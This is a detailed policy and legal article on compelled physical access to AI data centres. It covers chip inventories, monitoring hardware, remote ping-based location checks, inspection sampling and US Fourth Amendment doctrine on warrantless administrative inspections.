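# Compelled physical access to data centres for AI compute monitoring and safety hardware

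## Who controls an AI data centre, and what access means

Compelled physical access to data centres is the power to send people into the buildings where AI chips run, whether or not whoever controls the buildings consents. They would go in to count the chips, install monitoring equipment and return later to check it. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models; the best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). A data centre is the building, or campus of buildings, that provides these chips with electricity, cooling, network connections and guards. Kurzer, Chally and colleagues write in *From Cloud to Compliance*, a law firm's guide to the contracts behind these sites, that an AI-ready data centre generally needs thousands of chips.

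Governments are interested in AI chips because chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Training a large model takes equipment that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. States can restrict who buys advanced chips. Engineers can measure the work in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, so lawmakers can set numerical thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives these as the reasons why compute, the processing power used for AI, has become the most prominent means of control in legislation and treaty proposals. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

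The weak point is that companies report their own figures. In April 2026 Ansari found that EU, US and UK policy had all relied on this self-reporting, and that none of the three had an independent technical means of checking the figures. A January 2025 order had already revoked the US reporting rules.

Regulators can monitor AI computing without entering a data centre, and for an honest company that may be enough. Cloud providers already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Classifiers using power and network signals have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, Ansari reports, but this was in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested them against a company that disguises its workloads. Power readings alone cannot distinguish a training run from a large climate simulation. Much of this information also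 comes from the party being monitored, so the case for physical access is strongest where a regulator has some reason to doubt what it is told. Chips that metered their own use would reduce the need for visits. One estimate that Ansari cites is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread enough to matter.

Until then, inspectors have to bring the equipment in from outside. Monitoring hardware is anything an inspector places at a site to record or limit the use or location of AI chips, such as a seal, a camera or a separate verification server. The inspectorate is the body whose staff enter the site. It can be a national regulator, an exporting state's agency or an international organisation.

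### One campus and its keys

Suppose a company runs its chips in leased space on a campus with 100 megawatts of electrical capacity. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, cooling and networking, the campus can hold about 71,000 chips, or about 8,900 servers with eight chips each. The 1.4 kilowatts is an assumption for illustration. Faster chips tend to draw more power, as Kurzer and colleagues observe. At 2 kilowatts each, the same campus would hold only 50,000 chips.

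Kurzer and colleagues describe three ways to get such capacity: build it, lease space, or license computing from someone else's cloud. A single site often combines them. Under a co-location lease, several tenants put their own servers in one facility and run them independently, but share power, cooling, bandwidth and physical security. A tenant may instead hire a contractor to run the whole operation and supply the staff. The servers themselves may belong to a leasing company. The table gives a plausible division of keys at the 100 MW campus, loosely based on those contracts. The lender's row is a guess at a common position, since loan terms vary.

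| Party | What it holds | What it could refuse, if no law or contract obliges it to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Land, buildings, outer gate | Entry to the grounds; drilling, cabling or cameras on the structure |
| Operator (runs the site day to day) | Guards, badges, power and cooling systems | An escort; a power shutdown while someone fits a device |
| Tenant | Locked halls and cages, administrator passwords | Entry to its halls; opening a server; usage logs and customer lists |
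| Chip owner | Title to the servers | Any alteration of its equipment |
| Lender | A security interest, but no working key | Consent to changes that could lower the value of its collateral |
| Cloud customers | Remote logins, their own data and models | Permission to read their data, though they cannot keep anyone out of the building |

The host is whoever controls the site, which may be the landlord, the operator, the tenant, or several of them together. Lenders and cloud customers are not hosts, but either can restrict what a host can do. One party's consent does little to bind the others, so if only the landlord agrees, inspectors can go no further than the corridor outside the tenant's cage.

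Contracts complicate access even when all parties cooperate. Cloud providers usually promise their customers a minimum uptime and owe them credits when they miss it, so a provider that rents space in a data centre may owe credits if it switches off servers for an installation. Outside audits, however, are already familiar to data-centre companies. Large software vendors write audit rights into their licences and, as Kurzer and colleagues warn these companies, use them often enough to disrupt business. These audits are only loosely comparable to government inspection, because the customer agreed to them in advance and the auditor is seeking licence fees.

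### Four acts that go by the name of access

In discussions of compute governance, "access" can mean any of four acts, and a proposal that secures one may not secure the others.

Entering is the simplest form of access. Somebody lets the inspector through the gate and into the hall, where the inspector sees rows of closed cabinets. Looking goes further, and includes counting servers, opening them, reading serial numbers and copying records. Installing means fixing a device to the building, the network or the server. Keeping the device there is a separate step, and probably the most demanding because it is ongoing. The device needs space and electricity, the host has to leave it alone, and somebody has to return to check that the host has done so. Operators also replace AI chips continually, so a device attached to this year's server has to be moved when that server is replaced.

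A right of entry is a legal power to go into premises and look. It does not include a right of installation, which is a legal power to place equipment on premises and keep it there. For example, a food inspector's power to enter a restaurant kitchen does not by itself allow the inspector to leave a camera running in it.

Nvidia's practice shows that inspecting a data centre and monitoring its chips can be separate acts. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company makes "post-shipment verifications" at customers' sites to confirm that its products are still where they should be. The visitors have to enter and look, but they need not leave anything behind. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia also said it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to run Fleet Intelligence, software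 that verifies where the chips are. The software stays in place, and nobody from Nvidia has to enter the building to start the monitoring. By Nvidia's count, it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, though the only information it provides about a site is what those chips report.

### Three settings

An inspection depends heavily on who orders it. A domestic regulator has the law behind it, and can go to court or fine a host that will not comply. The host also has legal rights, so any dispute is about how far the regulator's powers extend. Governments can also demand information without sending an inspector. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

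An exporting state has no police powers on another state's territory, but it controls the supply of its chips and can attach conditions to export licences. One such condition is an end-use check, a visit by its officials to confirm that the goods are where the buyer declared and used as declared. The United States extended this leverage on 19 November 2026, when its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced a rule on data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a foreign data centre starts serving such customers with chips it already has, the owner, operator or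 other party making the transfer must also get authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US measure of a chip's computing power, added up across all the chips involved. The Vanguard USA cites a calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If the 100 MW campus held chips of that class, the tenant would cross the threshold by renting out about 1% of them, or some 94 servers out of 8,900. An inspector walking the halls could not tell those servers from the rest. The evidence would be in the tenant's customer records, so a power to enter would be of little use here without a power to inspect those records.

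Under a treaty, a state promises to admit inspectors, but the building usually belongs to a company that is not a party to the treaty, so the state needs some domestic power to make the company let them in. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. One scheme they outline would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, which the parties verify jointly, to run checks without exposing private data. Ansari is more pessimistic and thinks the mechanisms that treaties need most are the least mature. The disagreement may partly reflect where the equipment sits. The mechanisms Ansari lists as immature include meters and enforcement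 built into the chip, whereas Harack and colleagues' scheme adds hardware to the data centre. If so, the quicker approach also depends more on physical access to the data centre.

### Four kinds of host

Some hosts would cooperate but are bound by contract not to. Large cloud customers often insist on their own security terms, which can limit who sees their data, and a tenant that has signed those terms may be unable to invite an inspector in. A legal order can solve this problem, since confidentiality clauses commonly make an exception for disclosure that the law requires. Willing hosts also tend to have commercial reasons for cooperating. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Nvidia's software if that helped customers get approval for chips, but he worried about delays for customers who had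 already passed vetting.

Another type of host objects openly. It gives reasons, lobbies or sues, and normally complies if it loses. Its objections deserve an answer on the merits, though they can change with circumstances. For example, an industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia has since required some of its own customers to use location software.

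A host that does not answer may be stalling, or may not know who its tenants' customers are, and it is hard to tell which. The US remote-access rule treats both cases the same way. According to National Law Review, if a data centre "cannot or will not" give enough information, the exporter has a red flag that it must resolve before going ahead. This works well while the exporter still has a shipment to withhold. At a campus with 71,000 chips already running, the exporter can withhold only the next delivery, so an inspectorate that wants to see the existing chips needs a power it can use without waiting for a reply.

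A hostile host not only objects to monitoring but uses its control of the site to defeat it. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, describes an export-control case in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. The case is only loosely comparable to a working data centre, where an inspector could also check whether the servers draw power and carry traffic, which dummy servers do not. But the host of a live site has other advantages, such as control of the power, the network and the guards whenever the inspector is away.

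The four kinds can exist at the same site. The landlord of the 100 MW campus might welcome inspectors while the operator waits for its lawyers and the tenant swaps labels.

### Whether any law yet compels installation

As of 3 December 2026, no US federal law in force appears to oblige a private data centre to accept AI-specific monitoring hardware. The November export rule works through licences, customer checks and record-keeping. The newest federal statute on data centres, which President Trump signed on 3 December, deals with their electricity. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that new data centres will need plans to pay for the extra demand they create or to build their own supply. Nvidia's software requirement is a supplier's condition and applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. Ansari's finding about self-reported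 figures suggests that the EU and the UK have no such obligation either, but it concerns rules about compute and does not rule out one in some other statute. The laws of China and of individual US states need separate checking.

The closest candidate is the Chip Security Act, a US bill on exported chips. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The duty would fall on exporters, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), so it would not cover a US campus whose chips never leave the country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims any legal training but quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year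 after enactment to impose the requirement, and on Rehman's reading the department could choose to meet it with periodic on-site audits, without any device being installed.

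## What the hardware requires on site

Some devices disrupt the host more than others. A camera over a loading dock needs a bracket and a power socket, while installing a network tap, which copies the data passing between chips, can require unplugging cables that a training run is using.

The devices also differ in how ready they are. Ansari grades them on four levels: "currently deployable" (a product or working prototype exists), "near-term" (engineering work remains, but no new research is needed), "requires R&D" (the idea is plausible but has no working prototype), and "speculative" (only a concept exists). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, instead list what engineers still have to invent or build for each method. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start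 counting chips immediately, but that the vast majority of methods need years of research first. Harack and colleagues describe their approaches to verifying AI agreements as workable, and argue that investing in verification now can affect which agreements are politically possible later.

The table combines these ratings with estimates of the work on site. The entries on stoppages, return visits and the host's contribution are engineering judgements, and a pilot at a real data centre could change them.

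| Device | Where it goes | Do machines stop? | Return visits | What the host supplies | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and seals | Servers and rack doors | Only to read markings on the chips themselves | Every few months, and after repairs | Chip list, floor plan, escort | Inspection deployable now, chip registry near-term (Ansari) |
| Cameras | Exits, loading docks, aisles | No | Every few months, or when a feed fails | Mounts, power, data link | Could start immediately (Scher and Thiergart) |
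| Monitored entrances | Every door a server or chip could leave by | No, but deliveries slow down | Permanent staff, or remote watching with spot checks | Checkpoint, delivery records | Ordinary security equipment |
| Power meters | Grid connection, halls or racks | Not for clamp-on sensors; yes for meters wired into a circuit | About once a year, to recalibrate | Wiring plans, an electrician | Deployable for coarse readings, near-term for identifying AI work (Ansari) |
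| Network taps | Cables between servers | Yes, briefly, link by link | Whenever the cabling changes | Network map, rack space, a gap in the schedule | Taps and analysis both unfinished (Baker and colleagues) |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Around a server, or around a chip and a second processor | Yes | After every repair inside | Cooling, spare parts, servers for testing | Advanced versions require R&D (Ansari) |
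| Servers that re-run work | A secure room, on site or elsewhere | No, but the host must save records as it works | Regular security checks | Code, data, copies of the model | Requires R&D (Ansari) |

### Counting chips and watching the doors

For an inventory, the host first gives inspectors a list of every chip's serial number and position, which they compare with what they find. They can read the label on a server while it runs, but the chips sit inside under heat sinks, so reading their markings usually means switching the server off and taking it apart.

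Attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or software, is much quicker. But the signature depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical possession of the chip may be able to extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests, but doing so on a campus with 71,000 chips would be much harder.

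Inspectors can also seal a rack door or server lid with a numbered tag or strip that shows damage if anybody opens it, and the machine can keep running. But technicians have to break the seal to make repairs inside, and a broken seal looks the same whether they replaced a fan or removed chips. If one server in ten needs a hands-on repair each year, technicians at the 100 MW campus would break about 890 seals a year, or 17 a week. Unless an inspector attends each repair, the record will have gaps, so it might be cheaper to station somebody on site than to keep sending people back.

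Cameras require little from the host. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors install them at the first count, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave the building. The cameras do not show what the chips compute. A monitored entrance serves a similar purpose, with a checkpoint where staff or sensors examine whatever goes in and out. An eight-chip server weighs over 100 kilograms, so somebody wheeling one out is easy to spot, but a single chip module fits in a bag. If the operator replaces its servers every four years, about 43 leave and 43 arrive in an average week, so the inspectorate needs the delivery records to tell a replacement from a removal.

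### Measuring power and network traffic

Operators already meter their electricity, so a regulator may need only a copy of the readings and a way to check the meter. The readings are coarse, however. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.15% of the campus's capacity. A meter at the grid connection that is accurate to 1% could be off by a megawatt, enough to run about 700 chips. Meters on each hall or rack would narrow the error but would require installing and checking many more devices.

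Finer readings could help check a site's declarations. Baker and colleagues describe using power and other physical measurements to estimate how much computing a site did in total, then comparing that with the work it declared. This requires knowing how much power a given job should draw on given equipment, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Ansari found no published figures for how often power readings would raise a false alarm about AI training. A regulator could reasonably use power readings to decide where to send inspectors, but would need better evidence to impose a penalty.

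Network taps produce much more detail but are harder to install. To tap a link between servers, a technician can unplug a fibre-optic cable and insert a splitter that copies the light. If every chip has its own network port, as is common, the campus has 71,000 such links, and tapping them all at five minutes each takes about 5,900 hours. Chips in a training run also wait for one another, so unplugging a single cable can delay thousands of them. Inside a server, chips exchange data over circuit boards, so there is no cable to unplug. Baker and colleagues therefore think that some taps could be retrofitted but that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

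A tap on the campus's outside connection would be far easier to fit but would miss all traffic between chips inside the building. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from the traffic, even with every link tapped, that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared. Baker and colleagues also list this among the unsolved problems. A regulator that compelled a host to accept taps today would cause weeks of disruption to collect data it could only partly interpret.

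Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder network device that limits traffic rather than reading it. They would divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections could carry answers to users but would be too slow for training one large model across many groups. The campus would have about 555 groups. The arrangement needs physical access and monitoring but no access to the host's code, and they expect minor changes to existing equipment to be enough.

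Ansari rates such external limits as near-term and limits built into the chip as speculative. Training methods that need less communication could weaken both. Startups have already used these methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with those of the largest developers, so a limit might still slow a frontier training run. However, nobody has published a bandwidth limit that would stop such a run without disrupting legitimate scientific computing.

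### Enclosures and re-run work

The simplest tamper-evident enclosure is a locked and sealed cage around a server. It needs to let air or coolant through, and it complicates repairs just as a seal does. A more ambitious design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a second processor next to the AI chip inside a case that detects intrusion. All data to or from the chip passes through the second processor, which can record the chip's activity or restrict which other chips it works with. If somebody forces the case open, the device erases its secrets or permanently disables the chip.

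Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as having no working prototypes. The estimate assumed that somebody would do the work, so it was not necessarily wrong, but an inspectorate could not order these devices now. Passing all of a chip's data through a second processor may also slow the chip down, though nobody has measured by how much, and the host would bear the loss.

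Checking declared work by re-running parts of it removes the need for most of the monitoring hardware in the data hall. While a model trains, the host regularly saves a snapshot of it and a record of the data used since the last snapshot. An inspector later picks some of the intervals between snapshots at random. For each one, separate servers load the snapshot from the start of the interval, repeat the training and compare the result with the next snapshot. If the two match closely enough, the host probably did the work it declared.

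A small verification cluster could check a large site's work, though slowly. Suppose the host declares its work in blocks, each with 1,000 chips running for an hour, and the inspectorate wants to re-run 300 blocks, or 300,000 chip-hours. Nine servers with a total of 72 chips of the same kind would need nearly six months, while the whole campus could do the same computing in a little over four hours.

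Both the host and the inspectorate have to trust the verification servers. The host has to hand over copies of its model, which may be the most valuable thing it owns, and the inspectorate has to be sure the host has not tampered with the servers. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". A host might also write code or choose data specifically to pass a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop tests for this.

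Even a perfect re-run confirms only the work that the host declared. To rule out secret work, the inspectorate has to subtract the computing it has verified from all the computing the site could have done, which for 71,000 chips is 622 million chip-hours a year. If the chip count is wrong, the remainder is wrong too, so re-running work, the most advanced method in the table, depends on counting chips, the simplest.

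### What remote checks miss

An inspectorate would rather count chips without travelling. The leading remote method is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres of the server. A host can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it cannot make the signal arrive early. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

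Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes pings, satellite positioning and inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers.

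The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what pings and inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The team therefore recommends inspections as a supplement to pings, especially for following up suspicious results. Pings are also cheap in absolute terms. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million to set up and run several dozen trusted servers for several years.

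The study examined how to catch smuggled chips, but the scale of smuggling is uncertain. Tavenner quotes one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, with a median of 660,000, which is hard to compare with a count of chips. Nvidia disputes that the problem is large, citing recent court cases, which cover only detected smuggling. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, for *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that those cases put diversion below half of one percent.

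The cost comparison does not apply to the other equipment in the table. Pings can locate a chip, but a regulator needs something else to learn what the chip computes or which customer is using it. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains that a chip sends no reply when it is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet. The article also reports CSET's finding that pings could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 kilometres. This is enough to detect a move to another country, but not to a nearby warehouse.

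Other remote evidence can identify chips without showing where they are. Tom's Hardware reported that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 restricted Nvidia chips on China Telecom's network through monitoring software that outsiders could reach, but could not tell where the chips physically were.

The most awkward result for an inspectorate is a chip that does not respond. Suppose that 2% of the campus's chips are normally off, under repair or waiting as spares, so that 1,420 do not respond on an ordinary day. If the host secretly sells another 712, or 1% of the total, the number rises to 2,132. The host can say that more chips than usual are under repair, so someone has to go to the site and ask to see them.

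A video call costs less than a site visit, but Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the host can stage what the camera sees or generate the video with AI. She suggests using pings first, then sending people or asking for video when something looks wrong.

### How many servers to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of the listed servers instead of every one. If a fraction *m* of them is missing, the chance that *n* randomly chosen servers are all where they should be is about (1 − *m*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one missing is about 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. With 1% missing, the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

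At the campus, 1% is 89 servers. If a check takes ten minutes, the 300 checks take 50 hours, or about three days for two inspectors working separately. Checking all 8,900 would take nearly 1,500 hours. The 300 checks can also be split into 75 each quarter, which would give a 53% chance of finding at least one missing server per visit and 95% over the year, as long as the missing servers stay missing. Savings like these matter to an agency such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Avellar reports that the administration requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, and thinks that even this would not fully close the gap between its resources and its duties.

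Small losses are much harder to find. If only nine servers (0.1%) are missing, inspectors need to check about 2,500, more than a quarter of the site, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them missing.

Pings can make sampling far more efficient by narrowing the checks to chips that don't reply. In the earlier example, one in three of the silent chips had been sold, so checking eight of them at random would have a 96% chance of exposing the sale. This is a stronger reason to combine the two methods than the cost comparison alone. Narrowing the checks this way fails if the host has extracted the keys from the chips it sold and can answer pings in their place.

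If 300 checks find nothing missing, inspectors can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the listed servers are gone, but not that none are. This assumes that they can tell a dummy server from a real one. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that dummies like those in the warehouse case can pass a compliance inspection. If inspectors would recognise only half of the dummies, they would need about 600 checks for the same confidence. Making a server switch on and perform a calculation would be a better test than looking at it, but would take longer and need the host's help.

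It also matters whether inspectors count servers or the chips inside them. If a host takes one chip from each of 712 servers, 8% of the total, counting servers will never reveal the loss. An inspector who counts chips needs to check only about 36 servers for a 95% chance of finding one missing.

Checking the chips on the list will not reveal chips that were left off it, whether they are in an unmarked room or on another campus. A host with two sites could show inspectors the same servers twice, unless they visit both sites at once or leave seals behind. If the host learns in advance which racks inspectors will choose, the sample is not random and the formula does not apply. Employees may know about all of these evasions. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to being ready, though their effectiveness depends on how many employees are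 involved and how loyal they are.

### Retrofitting or building it in

Installing the hardware during construction doesn't require stopping any machines. Electricians can put in meters before the circuits are live, and technicians can add splitters as they lay the fibre. The builder can also leave the inspectorate a locked room with its own power. In a working data centre, the same jobs have to be scheduled around customers' use of the machines.

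The cost of retrofitting depends on whether installers can work on one server at a time. Taking each of the 8,900 servers out of service for two hours would lose about 142,000 chip-hours, or $285,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Shutting down the whole campus for a day would lose 1.7 million chip-hours, or $3.4 million. A host that rents out servers separately would lose an amount nearer the first figure. If a training run is using every chip, the loss could be nearer the second, even if installers disconnect only a few servers at a time.

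Building the equipment in does nothing for existing sites, and some of it may not outlast the current servers. A meter on the main power supply can stay for decades, but an enclosure may not fit the next generation of servers if their shape or cooling system changes. Baker and colleagues warn that owners may also have to replace insecure chips to get on-chip security features. They think off-chip devices could be the best way to adapt hardware that is already in use.

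A middle course is to install the equipment whenever the host replaces its servers. The racks are then empty and the cables unplugged anyway, so the host would avoid most of the disruption. On a four-year replacement cycle, the whole campus would have the equipment within four years, which is too slow for a regulator responding to an emergency. The inspectorate would need to be present on installation days or test the equipment afterwards, because otherwise the host's own contractors would be installing its monitoring devices unchecked.

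## Legal powers to enter and inspect

All of this work requires physical access to the site. If the host of the 100 MW campus refuses entry, the inspectorate needs a law that lets its staff in anyway. In the United States, it usually also needs a judge's approval or must give the host a chance to object before any penalty.

### Why US inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In two 1967 cases, the Supreme Court applied this rule to routine inspections as well as police searches.

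In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, San Francisco prosecuted a tenant who refused to let a housing inspector into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant but, as the Tenth Circuit explained in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), made it easy to get. Police searching for evidence of a crime must show probable cause to believe they will find it, but a housing inspector only has to show that the dwelling meets reasonable standards for inspecting the area, such as the time since the last visit or the type of building. The inspector doesn't need to know anything about the condition of that particular home. A court order based on this lower showing is called an administrative warrant. In an emergency, inspectors may enter without a warrant.

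The other case, *See v. Seattle*, concerned a locked commercial warehouse whose owner had refused to admit the fire department. The Supreme Court extended the warrant requirement to private business premises. A data centre is much like that warehouse, since it is also a locked building that the public never enters.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) added most of the practical detail. In September 1975, a federal workplace-safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The inspector had no warrant, so the firm's president, Bill Barlow, refused to let him into the employees' area. The government argued that requiring warrants would give businesses time to hide violations. The Court answered that most businesses would consent, and that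 an inspector who was turned away could get a warrant *ex parte* (without notifying the business) and return unannounced.

The government can get a warrant without suspecting the business of anything if it shows that it chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria. Suppose a statute required yearly inspections of every US site with more than 10,000 AI chips. An inspector could get a warrant for the campus by showing that it has 71,000 chips and that its inspection is due.

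The harder problem for AI monitoring is that no US statute appears to authorise data centre inspections specifically for that purpose. A warrant only enforces a power that legislation has already granted, as the Occupational Safety and Health Act did for the inspector in Barlow's.

Borrowing another agency's inspectors would be risky. *Short Circuit 419*, from the Institute for Justice's legal podcast, covers a Sixth Circuit case in which Michigan police tried to search a bar under cover of a regulatory inspection, after an employee who had been drinking at work was arrested for drunk driving. The court ruled against the police. Using safety inspectors to count chips would be a milder abuse because it is not a criminal investigation, but a host could make a similar objection.

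### The exception for closely regulated industries

Some businesses have to accept inspections without a warrant. The theory is that anyone who starts selling liquor or guns knows the government watches those trades closely and so can expect less privacy.

Even when a statute authorises warrantless inspections, the inspector may not be free to break in. In *Colonnade Catering* (1970), federal agents broke the lock on a caterer's liquor store. The Court accepted that Congress could authorise warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, but the statute made refusal punishable only by a fine and did not authorise force. The mining law in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) also ruled out forcible entry, so if a mine owner refused, the government had to ask a court for an injunction.

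*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned these cases into a test. Police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars, copied down the vehicle identification numbers and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. The Court first asked whether the industry was closely regulated. It then required three things of the inspection scheme:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
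2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute limits the inspections, through the certainty and regularity of its application, well enough to substitute for a warrant.

New York's scheme passed because the state had a car-theft problem, junkyards were the main market for stolen parts, and the parts moved through them quickly enough to justify surprise visits. The statute also limited the visits to business hours and to vehicles, parts and required records.

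In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed the exception by five votes to four. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot and faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The majority held that the city had to offer precompliance review, which lets an owner challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty for refusing.

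This adds little work for the inspector. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, a formal demand for records, without probable cause. A hearing is needed only if the owner objects, and if the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will alter the register, police can guard it until the hearing. The government can still make surprise visits with an *ex parte* warrant, because a judge has already reviewed the demand. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought a quick look at a guest register was reasonable without these steps.

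The majority also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated. It noted that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in that category: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Hotels need licences and have to meet sanitary standards, but so do many other businesses.

### How far lower courts have stretched the exception

Lower courts have applied the exception more widely. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against warrantless inspections, lists 18 other trades that lower courts have placed under it, including banks, barbershops, taxidermists and sellers of rabbits for research. Most of those rulings came before *Patel*, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit applied the exception to massage businesses in California in *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte*. According to a case summary by Midpage, the court held that *Patel* did not control the case and that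 a closely regulated business has no right to precompliance review.

In June 2024, the Tenth Circuit revived the Fourth Amendment claims in *Johnson v. Smith*, which a district court had dismissed. Scott Johnson trains hunting dogs at his home in Kansas, where state law allowed inspectors to visit kennels without a warrant or notice. A licence holder who was unavailable within 30 minutes owed a $200 fee. The Tenth Circuit named four factors for deciding whether an industry is closely regulated: the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive the regulations are, whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, and whether the industry would threaten public welfare if left unregulated. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger to public welfare as one factor among several, while the Eighth seems to treat it as a requirement.

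The case returned to the district court, which ruled for Johnson in June 2025. The court found that 34 years of regulation was too short a history, that only nine states had similar inspections of such kennels, and that training dogs was not inherently dangerous (*Johnson v. Smith*, 2025, reproduced on animallaw.info). It also found that Kansas had not shown that it needed to inspect without warrants. The state had been able to seek warrants since 2012 but had never done so, although both sides agreed that getting one could take 15 minutes or less.

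The judge permanently barred routine surprise inspections of boarding and training kennels without a warrant. She also struck down the rule that accepting a licence counted as consent to such inspections. Kansas can still inspect before issuing a first licence or after a complaint. The state agriculture department said it respects the decision and is complying, according to AgWeb's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*.

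### Whether AI data centres are closely regulated

The best argument that data centres qualify for warrantless inspection is that the work done in them may be dangerous. In *Dewey* the Court rejected the idea that only industries with a long history of regulation could qualify, because the government could then never inspect a new and hazardous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. If Congress found that training the most capable AI models posed a comparable risk, the sites where they are trained might qualify despite having almost no regulatory history.

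Junkyards are also a useful comparison, though an imperfect one. A junkyard is not especially dangerous, but it can conceal an illegal trade in parts with serial numbers, as can a data centre that secretly sells its chips to smugglers. New York had evidence that junkyards were the main market for stolen parts, whereas chips smuggled to China end up outside the United States. The government would therefore have to show that US data centres are a significant source of smuggled chips.

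The arguments against are stronger today. US data centres follow building, fire, electrical and environmental rules, but so do many other large buildings. The US has no licensing system for AI computing and no tradition of surprise inspections for it. Most of what data centres do, such as handling payroll, films and medical records, is also harmless. The majority in *Patel* observed that practically any business premises can be used for crime, and that this does not make hotels intrinsically dangerous. A data centre owner would make the same argument.

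Congress could not fix this just by passing a law that orders inspections. The Tenth Circuit read *Patel* to mean that an inspection rule cannot by itself make an industry closely regulated, because otherwise every such rule would justify itself. Data centres would also need other substantial regulation, such as licences, chip registers, security standards and incident reports. The Third Circuit has doubted that even mandatory inspections could lower the expectation of privacy in an industry that long predates them, and data centres have existed for decades.

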